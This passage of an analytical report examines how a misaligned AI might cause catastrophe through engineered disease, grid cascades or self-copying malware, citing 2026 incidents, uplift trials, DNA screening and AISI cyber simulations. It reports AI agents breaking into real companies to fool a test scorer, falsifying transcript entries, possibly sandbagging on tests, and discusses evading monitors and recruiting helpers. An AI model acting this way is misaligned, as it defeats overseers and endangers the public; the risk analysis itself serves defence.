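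The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. It began investigating within an hour, according to Cyber Daily. AISI reacted far faster than OpenAI or Anthropic did, but the agents still had about three days before AISI noticed the transfers.

AISI had made such behaviour easier. Out-Law reports that AISI disabled some safeguards, deliberately gave the agents internet access and did not tell them explicitly what they were forbidden to do online. So 8% is not an estimate of how often these models would misbehave in ordinary use.

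The agents at OpenAI were more reluctant to deceive a person directly. One of them considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and consulted the message board. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), and the first agent accepted this. Both belonged to a group that was breaking into other people's computers, so their scruples were selective and a developer could not safely rely on them.

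An AI that presses a stranger to approve some code is also asking for much less than one that hires people for months of physical work. It could approach many people with little effort, which would help it find the few who don't ask questions. But if one person in 200 would agree and the AI contacted 1,000, it would gain about five helpers and leave about 995 people with a strange message that they might report. It would do better to target people carefully, which requires knowing a lot about them beforehand.

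### Did the agents want to do harm?

No AI in these incidents was known to be trying to cause a catastrophe. METR found that most of the agents attacking Hugging Face were trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent decided not to restart or delete machines because of the ethical risks, though it kept exploring the company's systems. Anthropic saw no evidence that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own.

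That is reassuring about the agents' goals, but not about what they would do to achieve them. Hundreds of them broke into a real company to cheat on a test. METR did not investigate whether they would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances, so we can't tell from this attack where they would have stopped.

The models were also running without the protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same test. These protections matter less for the newest models, because developers test those models internally with safeguards off before release. An AI with a dangerous aim could begin its preparations during that testing.

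It would also have a better reason to hide than these agents did. They worked hard to deceive the scorer, and they falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts METR studied, mostly as small tests, but they rarely seemed interested in deceiving people. METR relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and warns that it may have missed more serious deception. Developers still took weeks or months to understand what fairly careless agents were doing. We only know about the incidents that somebody found, and a careful agent might take longer to find.

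Axios reports that an AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and gaining access to real-world systems before it could cause the worst outcomes. The 2026 incidents are evidence that agents can already get into some of those systems. But neither the developers nor AISI described an agent obtaining money, equipment or help with physical work, so an attack that needs these still looks much harder to prepare than one that needs only computers.

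## Disease that spreads by itself

A contagious disease would require a lot of physical preparation from an AI but almost nothing afterwards. It fits the definition of a one-shot action better than any other route because an infection spreads without anyone deciding to pass it on. A war, by contrast, lasts only while people keep deciding to fight.

### How far an epidemic can spread

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If *R* is 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight, and the 20th round adds about a million new cases. If *R* is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

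Growth slows as infected people increasingly meet others who have already had the disease. A textbook equation gives *z*, the share of the population that has caught it by the time the epidemic ends:

*z* = 1 − exp(−*R z*)

Each infected person has, on average, *R* contacts that could pass on the disease. If a share *z* of the population is infected at some point, the average person has *R* × *z* such contacts with infected people. If contacts happen at random, the chance of having none is exp(−*R z*). Only people who have none escape infection.

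Because *z* is on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trying values. With an *R* of 2, suppose that 80% of people catch the disease. The average person then has 1.6 risky contacts, and the chance of having none is about 20%, so about 80% are infected, which matches the guess. With an *R* of 3, about 94% of people catch the disease.

The equation has no term for whoever started the epidemic, and the share of people it predicts will be infected never reaches 100%. Even with an *R* of 10, about 370,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people would escape infection by chance alone.

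Real epidemics usually fall short of these figures, because people don't mix at random or carry on as normal while others are dying. If people cut their risky contacts by 40% and kept this up, an *R* of 2 would become 1.2, and the share infected would fall from 80% to about 31%. A cut of more than half would end the epidemic, though it could return if people relaxed too soon. Vaccines reduce the number of people the disease can infect, but a new disease would probably spread for months before anyone had one.

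An epidemic also slows sooner when some people have many more contacts than others. The people with the most contacts tend to catch the disease early, and once they are immune or dead they stop passing it on.

An epidemic can be a global catastrophe without infecting nearly everyone. If 80% of people caught a disease that killed 1% of those it infected, about 65 million would die. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, by O'Prey and Teran, describes a February 2025 exercise in which senior leaders faced a fictional pandemic with a similar death toll. An extremist group had used AI to help engineer the disease, which infected more than 850 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, and killed 60 million. More than 99% of people would have survived.

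### When too many workers are missing

The deaths in that exercise would probably not be enough to cause collapse. Absence from work is a bigger danger at first, because it affects many more people at once. Workers stay at home because they are ill, looking after relatives or afraid.

Small teams of specialists are especially vulnerable. A control room might have six qualified operators and need at least three of them. If each has a 30% chance of being absent, and the absences are independent, the chance that fewer than three turn up is about 7%. If the chance of each being absent is 50%, that figure rises to about 34%. The real risk could be higher, because people who share a room can infect one another.

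A neighbouring team might cover for a missing one, but not if teams are missing everywhere. Power stations need deliveries, drivers need food, and food shops need electricity. A shortage in one industry makes it harder for people in the others to keep working, even if they never caught the disease.

If most patients recover within a few weeks, society can probably get through the worst period by postponing less urgent work. Deaths are harder to make up for, because training a replacement can take years and the trainers may have died too. No modern industrial economy has lost a fifth of its workers to disease, so we don't know how large a loss would cause collapse.

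The same loss would eventually shut down the AI, because the workers who sustain it live in the same cities as everyone else. But the AI would not stop immediately. If *R* were 2 and each round of infection took a week, it would take 30 weeks for one case to lead to a billion new cases a week, even if nothing slowed the spread. Power stations would have enough staff for much of that time. The AI might use those months to hinder the response, but investigators could use them to trace the disease to the AI and switch it off. That would prevent a second attack, although the disease would go on spreading.

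### Would isolation protect the survivors?

RAND argues that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave survivors. The argument relies partly on communities cutting themselves off before the first case arrives and staying isolated until the danger has passed, which is hard for a place that imports its food or medicine. Suppose 1,000 communities shut themselves off and each has a 10% chance per month of letting the disease in. After a year, about 280 would still be free of it, so isolation could fail in most places and still save the species.

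Mirror bacteria might be an exception. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary life. Nobody has made one, and scientists writing in *Science* have warned against trying. If such bacteria could live in the wider environment, they might reach an isolated community without a human carrier, and keeping visitors out would no longer be enough to protect it. RAND's argument about scattered populations would then be weaker, as it is for greenhouse gases.

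The US government adopted a policy in July 2026 against several kinds of high-risk biological research. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, points to a footnote that includes the creation of mirror organisms. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the policy works by denying federal funding, so it has much less effect on laboratories that don't need that funding.

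### Can AI teach a beginner the laboratory work?

Biological attacks have been very rare. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that this is because most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the expertise and resources. AI could supply some of the expertise, and a misaligned AI might have both the expertise and the motive.

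Uplift is the added chance of success that AI help gives someone attempting a task. The best evidence about uplift in a real laboratory comes from a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the work of making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 people could also use leading AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

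Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The AI group did get further on average, and 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group.

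*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, explains why the main result is so fragile. Completing the whole sequence requires success at every core task, so very few people manage it, and one or two lucky participants can greatly change the comparison. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

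The conditions were easier than a real attack in some ways. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask anyone to join the steps into a complete project. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

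The models in this trial are also out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that wrong advice from the AI could explain many of the failures. Models released in 2026 no longer make those mistakes. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, although novices can still fail by carrying out correct advice badly. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, partly because such trials are slow. According to METR (2026), this one took four people more than a year, by which time developers had replaced the models it tested.

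AI helps beginners much more when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. However, the blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that beginners' accuracy was still only about 17% with AI, up from about 5% without it.

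The models working alone often did better than the beginners they were helping, so a human attacker may leave some of the AI's ability unused. An AI acting for itself wouldn't need to wait for a beginner to ask the right question. A trial of human beginners could therefore underestimate how well an AI would plan an attack. It could also overestimate what an AI could do by itself, because the participants were able to do physical work.

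### How much does tacit knowledge protect us?

Tacit knowledge is as relevant to making a disease as it is to making chips. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) argues that the need for such knowledge is a much weaker barrier than safety tests assume. It discusses a terrorist who succeeded at difficult chemistry, and argues that an AI can put into words most of what a technical project needs. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 and judged their guidance on dangerous laboratory work to be accurate.

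Those conversations show that the models could give good instructions, but not that a beginner could follow them. Hong and colleagues tested that directly, and most of their participants failed. Their results also give some support to Brent and McKelvey, because one task that experts thought would rely heavily on tacit knowledge was easier than expected. More than half of the internet group and 69% of the AI group completed it. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model, which suggests that people can learn some hands-on skills by watching videos.

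The need for tacit knowledge probably makes an attack slower and less reliable, but we don't know by how much. It is a stronger barrier for an AI working through hired helpers, who would need the skills themselves, than for one that could recruit an experienced scientist.

### From test results to the chance of an epidemic

A test score doesn't tell a government how many people might die. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates this for attacks by individuals or very small groups. His model has six parameters:

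- the number of people with a given level of scientific training
- the share of them who could do the laboratory work
- the share who would be caught or stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

He bases his estimates on past cases, interviews with experts, forecasts and comparisons with other kinds of rare event. He estimates that about 89,000 people could make a suitable virus today without being stopped, and that there is a 0.15% chance each year of an epidemic caused by such an attack. He puts the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic at about 20%, so his figures imply that each of these people has roughly a one in 12 million chance of trying in a given year.

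Righetti then imagines an AI that enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and also helps attackers make workable plans. The number of capable people rises about elevenfold, but the annual chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, to 1.0%, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try. Over ten years, the chance rises from about 1.5% to nearly 10%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, averaged over many years with no epidemic and a few with perhaps millions of deaths.

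These numbers are very uncertain. His range for the second case runs from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) reviewed the model, and their median estimates were an annual chance of 0.6% and 8,000 expected deaths. Their estimates were close to his, which is mildly reassuring about his judgement, but they worked within his model and had just as little history to learn from.

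In the trial, the share of people who completed the core tasks was slightly lower with AI, so the results showed no sign of the ten-point increase that Righetti imagines. Neither the trial nor his calculation covers an AI that starts an attack itself. To adapt his calculation, we would have to replace the parameters about human attackers with the chances that an AI aims to attack, completes the work and avoids detection. We have no past cases from which to estimate those chances. The last two parameters could stay much the same, because they describe what happens after release.

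Righetti's model also treats potential attackers as separate individuals, most of whom never try. Copies of one AI might all share the same aim, as most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. Multiplying the number of copies by a tiny chance that each one attacks would then be misleading, because the copies might all be safe for years and then all become dangerous after one bad training run.

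### What developers have found

AI companies use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger protections. In June 2025, OpenAI expected its coming models to reach its "high" level in biology. *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025) describes that level as meaningful help for beginners with basic relevant training.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had treated Claude Opus 5 the same way in July. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an update to the threshold for new weapons,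 so findings from before and after the change may not be strictly comparable.

MCNAIR notes in an outside review that the September finding is based mostly on tests run by people, in which the model fell short on strategic judgement, expert ideas and reliable technical guidance. Such tests can reveal weaknesses that an automated score would not show. But they are slow to repeat for every new model, and different testers might get better results from the same model.

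A misaligned AI could also do badly on a biology test on purpose. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, released in November, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to suspect that they were being tested. This makes a low score less reassuring, because a model that recognizes a test has an opportunity to hide what it can do, though it isn't evidence that these models hid any ability in biology.

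Both companies' thresholds are about how much a model could help people. CB-2 is the more relevant of Anthropic's two for an AI acting alone, because such an AI would have to work without human experts. But a model could reach CB-2 without being able to do physical lab work.

The protections are also mostly meant to prevent human misuse. The public version of Anthropic's November model blocks most biology research requests and passes them to an older model, while vetted organizations can apply for fuller access. This helps keep dangerous knowledge from customers, but the AI still has it. A filter could restrain a misaligned AI only if it also checked what the AI did inside the company, including during training and testing.

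### Who would do the physical work?

Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that any AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, obtained materials for one or run unsupervised experiments towards one. In principle, an AI could now help design a biological weapon, but somebody would still have to make it. Scientists have used AI to design new viruses, according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), though these infect bacteria and not people.

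An AI would need either people it had persuaded or deceived into helping, or a laboratory where machines do the work. Companies are building laboratories where robots handle routine tasks around the clock, and some of these accept instructions in ordinary language. They are still a small part of the industry. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* (2026) reports a survey of 300 industry leaders. Only 1% saw AI delivering value in the wet lab (where scientists handle living material), while more than half saw it doing so in paperwork for regulators.

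According to the same article, drug companies increasingly insist that a person review what an AI produces before it reaches any important outside system. This is useful protection against a misaligned AI if the reviewer understands the output and has time to read it. Automation will give laboratories a reason to cut back on such reviews, because a laboratory that can run experiments all night loses much of the benefit if it has to wait for someone to approve each one in the morning.

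Automated laboratories also keep detailed records and have an operator who can refuse a job. An AI would probably find it harder to hide its work there than on an ordinary computer. But as robots take over more of the work, fewer people will be in the room to notice something odd.

### Checking orders for DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Customer checks matter particularly for an AI because it has no laboratory or professional standing of its own and would have to act through someone who does.

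On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new DNA screening policy, due to take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious requests and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorized. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

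The policy doesn't cover buyers who use only private money, although many suppliers may find it simpler to screen everybody. A future president could also revise it. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend screening to the whole market, and bills are before both chambers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

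National rules can't cover a global industry by themselves. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks US rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the targets that the funder Sentinel Bio has set for 2030. More than 80% of providers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even then, some dangerous orders could get through, so another target is that an attacker shouldn't easily be able to tell which providers are weak. That uncertainty could deter an attacker that has to stay hidden, even if coverage is only partial.

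### Detecting an outbreak and protecting workers

If prevention fails, early detection can save many lives. If cases double every week, raising the alarm five weeks earlier means responding when there are 1/32 as many new cases. Disease surveillance also has an advantage over monitoring the AI, because a misaligned AI might learn to deceive the people watching its computer, but it can't keep infected people from showing up in hospitals once the pathogen is released.

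*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises run for RAND with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. The scenario was a pandemic that began with the accidental release of a virus made with AI. Participants named better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop. This is expert opinion, not a measurement of how quickly current systems would detect a new disease, but it suggests that the people who would have to respond consider those systems inadequate.

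Governments are beginning to spend more on biosecurity. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its work includes speeding up vaccine and medicine research and preventing AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

The same article lists RAND's recommended layers of defence: restricting access, screening precursors, detecting misuse, and deterrence and response. Most of these would help against an AI as well as a person. Deterrence would help least, because an AI that doesn't expect to survive its attack has little to fear from punishment.

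Protective equipment would matter most for the workers everyone else depends on. With an *R* of 3, about 94% of people would eventually catch the disease. If equipment blocked 90% of a worker's risky contacts, that worker's chance of infection would fall to about 25%. This assumes the worker is protected everywhere, including at home, where people are least likely to wear a mask, so workers might have to live apart from their families during the worst weeks.

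Reusable respirators already exist, and they work even before anyone has identified the disease, but it is hard to have enough of them in the right places when an outbreak begins. In 2020, hospitals in several rich countries ran short of ordinary protective equipment within weeks, and power stations and food depots would probably have been a lower priority for supplies. Stockpiling equipment for workers at such sites would reduce the risk that an epidemic turns into a collapse. It would also help keep the AI's own power on, but that drawback is small compared with the benefit of keeping the power on for everyone else.

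## Failures that spread through power grids and computer networks

A power grid can fail across a whole country in under two minutes, whereas an epidemic takes months to infect most of a population. Failures spread through a grid because when one part stops, the others have to carry its load, and any that can't will stop too.

Suppose five power lines carry 80 units of electricity each and can carry at most 100. If one line fails, the other four have to carry 100 each, which causes no blackout but uses up all the spare capacity. If a second line fails, the remaining three would have to carry about 133 each, so they fail as well.

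Operators could stop the cascade by cutting off some customers. If they reduced the total from 400 units to 300 in time, three lines could carry it. They could also run every line at 60 units from the start, so that any two could fail without overloading the rest, but then 40% of the capacity would go unused on a normal day.

In a real grid, automatic switches are designed to disconnect a line or generator before it is damaged. This puts more strain on the rest of the grid but protects the equipment, so engineers can usually switch it back on within hours or days.

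### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) presents a mathematical model of this kind of mutual dependence. The simplest version pairs each power station with one computer, and neither works without the other.

In the model, a computer or power station works only while it is connected, directly or through others, to the main part of its own network. Some power stations fail at random, and their computers fail with them. This cuts off other computers, which stop too, along with the power stations that rely on them. That isolates more power stations, and failures keep spreading back and forth between the two networks until no more computers or stations stop.

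Suppose each computer and each power station links to four others of its own kind on average. A single network would keep a connected core until random failures had removed 75% of it, but the two interdependent networks would lose theirs once about 39% had failed. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that a single network breaks down gradually, while interdependent ones can collapse abruptly. In this example, about 31% of the system still works just before the 39% threshold and almost none of it just after.

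Some networks have a few hubs with many links. Hubs help a single network withstand random failures, but Buldyrev and colleagues found that they make interdependent networks more vulnerable to such failures, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in another.

Real grids have protections that the model leaves out. Control rooms have batteries and generators, staff can run some equipment by hand, and people repair what breaks. The model helps explain why two systems that look robust separately could collapse together, but we can't use its thresholds to work out how much damage a particular country could withstand.

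### Overload and self-copying software

An overload usually stops spreading within minutes. After that, the harm comes from the lack of electricity and grows until engineers restore the supply. Food spoils within days, for example, and hospitals begin to run out of generator fuel.

Self-copying software can spread from each infected computer to others until people have cleaned or disconnected every infected machine. An AI could write the software, release it and then stop running. If the AI copied itself instead, it would still be running somewhere, so the attack would not be a one-shot action.

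The two mechanisms can combine, since software that disabled enough control systems might cause an overload. But a blackout can also limit the software's spread, because computers without electricity can't infect others.

### The blackouts of 2003 and 2025

On 14 August 2003, power failed in parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2017) puts the cost at about $6 billion and says the blackout contributed to at least 11 deaths.

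The grid failed without an attack. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) reports that the final investigation blamed operator error, problems with line maintenance and a lack of reactive power in the Ohio company FirstEnergy's region. Reactive power is a part of the electrical flow that does no useful work, but equipment must supply or absorb the right amount to keep the voltage steady.

Spain had the opposite problem on 28 April 2025, when the voltage rose too high. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, brought together 49 experts to investigate. Their *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes how generators disconnected as the voltage rose. Those generators then no longer absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

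The panel found no single root cause. Many wind and solar plants did not respond to changes in voltage, and some conventional power stations did less to control voltage than the rules required. Earlier that day, operators had calmed some oscillations in the grid, but this also raised the voltage. Spain had equipment that could have lowered it, but staff had to connect the equipment by hand and ran out of time.

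Three large losses of generation, totalling about 2,000 megawatts, began the final collapse. They equalled only about 8% of the demand Spain lost, which Digital Substation puts at 25,638 megawatts. Spain's ordinary power lines to France and Morocco disconnected just 24 seconds after the first loss. Spain and Portugal both had automatic plans for cutting off customers, and these activated, but they were designed for a different kind of cascade and could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

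More than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine. Engineers then had to perform a black start, which means restarting the grid using power stations that can start without outside electricity. The engineers restored power to small areas first and then joined them together. Power Peak Digest reports that some early attempts failed, but eight of these areas were running in Spain by 15:30, three hours after the blackout. Operators restored Portugal's transmission system by 00:22 the next day and Spain's by 04:00.

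ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) confirms that the blackout in Spain and Portugal caused no significant disturbance elsewhere in Europe, apart from a brief disruption in a small part of France. Power lines had disconnected and isolated the failure, and a neighbouring grid that still worked could help with the restart. An overload also can't spread from Europe to North America, because no power line connects their grids. An attacker that wanted a worldwide blackout would have to start many separate cascades, and if they all succeeded, no country would have a neighbour with a working grid to help it restart.

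### NotPetya

Software crosses oceans much more easily. In June 2017, a program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and made the data on their computers unreadable. The White House blamed the Russian military and called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history.

*NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) describes how the malware of that name hit Maersk, the Danish company that then controlled almost a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. Computers in offices and ports across the world went down within minutes. Staff took about two hours to disconnect the company's global network, and 17 of its 76 ports could not load or unload ships properly. Employees at those ports could do very little for days, before they began using paper records and taking orders through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts.

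Maersk had backups of most of its servers but not of the roughly 150 that controlled access to the network. The company had designed these servers to restore one another, but the attack wiped nearly all of them at once. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected the office before the software reached it. An employee carried the data to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew with it to Britain. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, but a full recovery took nearly two months.

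Maersk estimated its losses at $250–300 million, and the White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. That was about 0.01% of the world's economic output that year, so a global catastrophe would have to be far worse. But the attack also interrupted the drug company Merck's production of medicines and vaccines, which people need in an emergency.

The software also infected Rosneft and Gazprom, two large Russian state companies. If Russia's military could not keep its attack from reaching Russian companies, an AI might not be able to keep self-copying software from reaching the companies that supply its electricity.

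### What would make an outage last for months?

Outages last much longer if equipment is broken rather than switched off. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, are particularly hard to replace. Manufacturers often build them to order, and production takes 12 to 24 months, according to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023).

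The wait would be longer if many transformers failed together. Suppose a disaster destroyed 300 transformers and the surviving factories could build 60 a year. The last replacement would arrive after five years, even if the factories had enough electricity. In the meantime, operators could share the remaining supply by giving each district power for a few hours a day, as Ontario did on a smaller scale in 2003.

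A grid with working equipment can still be hard to restart. Engineers at different sites have to coordinate, but phone networks fail as their batteries run down. Backup generators need diesel, and fuel depots need electricity to pump it. If the first attempts at a black start take too long, the battery power and diesel needed for the next attempt may have run out. The Iberian panel therefore recommended improving black-start capability, testing and communications.

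Self-copying software also makes recovery harder, because engineers have to clean a network before they can safely reconnect it. If a company cleaned 99.9% of 45,000 infected PCs, 45 would still be infected, and any of them might restart the spread. Offline backups help a great deal, and so does dividing a network into sections so that an infection in one office cannot reach all the others.

An outage could also last for months if a pandemic kept maintenance workers at home, though Moersdorf and colleagues think the disease would have to be considerably deadlier than COVID-19. They list coordinated cyberattacks on many grids as a possible cause of global infrastructure loss, but note that attacks on power systems have been fairly limited so far.

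### Food after a global loss of infrastructure

If electricity stayed off across the world, farmers would lose fertilizer, pesticides, fuel and electric irrigation pumps. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated the effect on yields of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which together provide 57% of the calories people eat. They compared farms in different places to learn how yields vary with these inputs, climate and soil, then used the results to predict yields without the inputs.

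In the first year, farmers could use stored fuel and fertilizer. The world has about 147 million tonnes of diesel above ground, and agriculture uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, so tractors could keep running if governments reserved the diesel for farms. But the fertilizer surplus would cover only about an eighth of a year's use. Yields would fall by 15% for soybeans, 30% for maize, 32% for rice and 37% for wheat. In the second year, with all the stocks gone, losses would be 35% to 48%.

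Yields would fall most in North America and Oceania, by almost 48% in the second year. African farms use fewer industrial inputs, so their yields would fall by only about 26% on average over the two phases.

Losing half the harvest would not necessarily starve half the population, because farmers now feed a lot of maize and soybeans to animals. People could eat these crops instead, and the study assumes that they would kill most of their livestock. It also assumes that farmers would still receive supplies and that some food distribution would continue. That may be too optimistic for a city whose fuel stations and traffic control have stopped working. The researchers also lacked suitable data on improved crop varieties, and they think this omission probably makes their loss estimates too low.

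People would also adapt in ways that can't be predicted by comparing farms. Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* quotes a warning that farm households respond to economic incentives. If food became very valuable, people might plant gardens and clear more land, and millions of people without other work could do some of the work of the machinery.

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) uses the second-year losses to estimate that most countries would lose between 25% and 50% of their imports of these crops. The model assumes that a country's exports fall by the same percentage as its yields, which probably underestimates importers' losses. Suppose a country normally eats 70% of its harvest and exports 30%. If it lost 40% of its harvest, the model would have it export 18% of a normal harvest. But its whole harvest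 would be only 60% of normal, which is less than its own people usually eat, so its government might ban exports altogether.

### How many people would die in a long blackout?

The best-known estimates of deaths come from American warnings about electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy from nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that can damage electrical equipment. Congress set up a commission to study the threat. In testimony quoted by Power Magazine, former CIA director James Woolsey cited one estimate that two-thirds of Americans would die within about a year and another that 90% would die.

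The 90% figure is poorly sourced. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett took it from a novel and put it to the commission's chairman at a congressional hearing in July 2008. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes the hearing but presents the figure as the chairman's own warning. It also quotes another commission member, who said that an outage of more than a year would kill tens of millions of people, "perhaps a great deal more".

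Harvest losses alone don't easily explain a 90% death toll. Moersdorf and colleagues suggest that North American farms would still produce about half their usual yields, and the United States normally exports a lot of grain and feeds a lot to animals. For 90% of people to die, most of the deaths would have to come from dirty water, disorder, untreated illness and the failure to move food into cities. How many people these would kill depends heavily on whether people organize rationing, leave the cities and get help from abroad.

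Experts also disagree about how much equipment a pulse would break. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) argues that the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry, makes optimistic assumptions that play down the threat. This dispute is about how likely a year-long outage is, so someone who accepts the industry's view of the damage could still think that such an outage would kill tens of millions of people.

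No modern country has lost its whole grid for a year, so all these numbers are partly guesses. Tens of millions of deaths seem plausible in a country the size of the United States if help never came. That would count as a global catastrophe on this scale of harm, and it could become a collapse if many countries lost their grids at the same time.

### AI attacks on simulated networks

An AI would have to break into many well-defended systems to cause anything like this. The UK's AI Security Institute tests how close AI models are to that ability by letting them attack simulated networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of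 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, some of the improvement could be luck. But a small gain in reliability makes a big difference over 32 steps. If the steps were independent and equally hard, raising the success rate on each step from about 96.3% to about 98.4% would double the completion rate from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10.

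The results on industrial equipment are more relevant to a power grid. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes "Cooling Tower" as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview never finished it. AISI noted that the model had got stuck on the ordinary computer network, so the failure was weak evidence of how skilled it was with industrial systems. The newer version finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so.

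Both simulated networks are small, and AISI gives the model access to them at the start. Nobody defends them, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore cannot say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A power company's staff might notice an intruder early and cut off its access. Even a successful attack on one industrial site would probably not cause a blackout, because operators design grids to survive the loss of any single power station.

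AISI told the models what to attack, but it also limited their computation and expects that they would have done better with more. Since then, developers have released stronger models, and in the incidents of July 2026, agents got into the systems of real companies during tests. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Defenders are also using AI to find and fix weaknesses, so an attacker's chances depend on how quickly power companies make the repairs. AISI plans to add active defenders to its simulations, which should give a better idea of the risk.

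### Cutting off the attacker's own electricity

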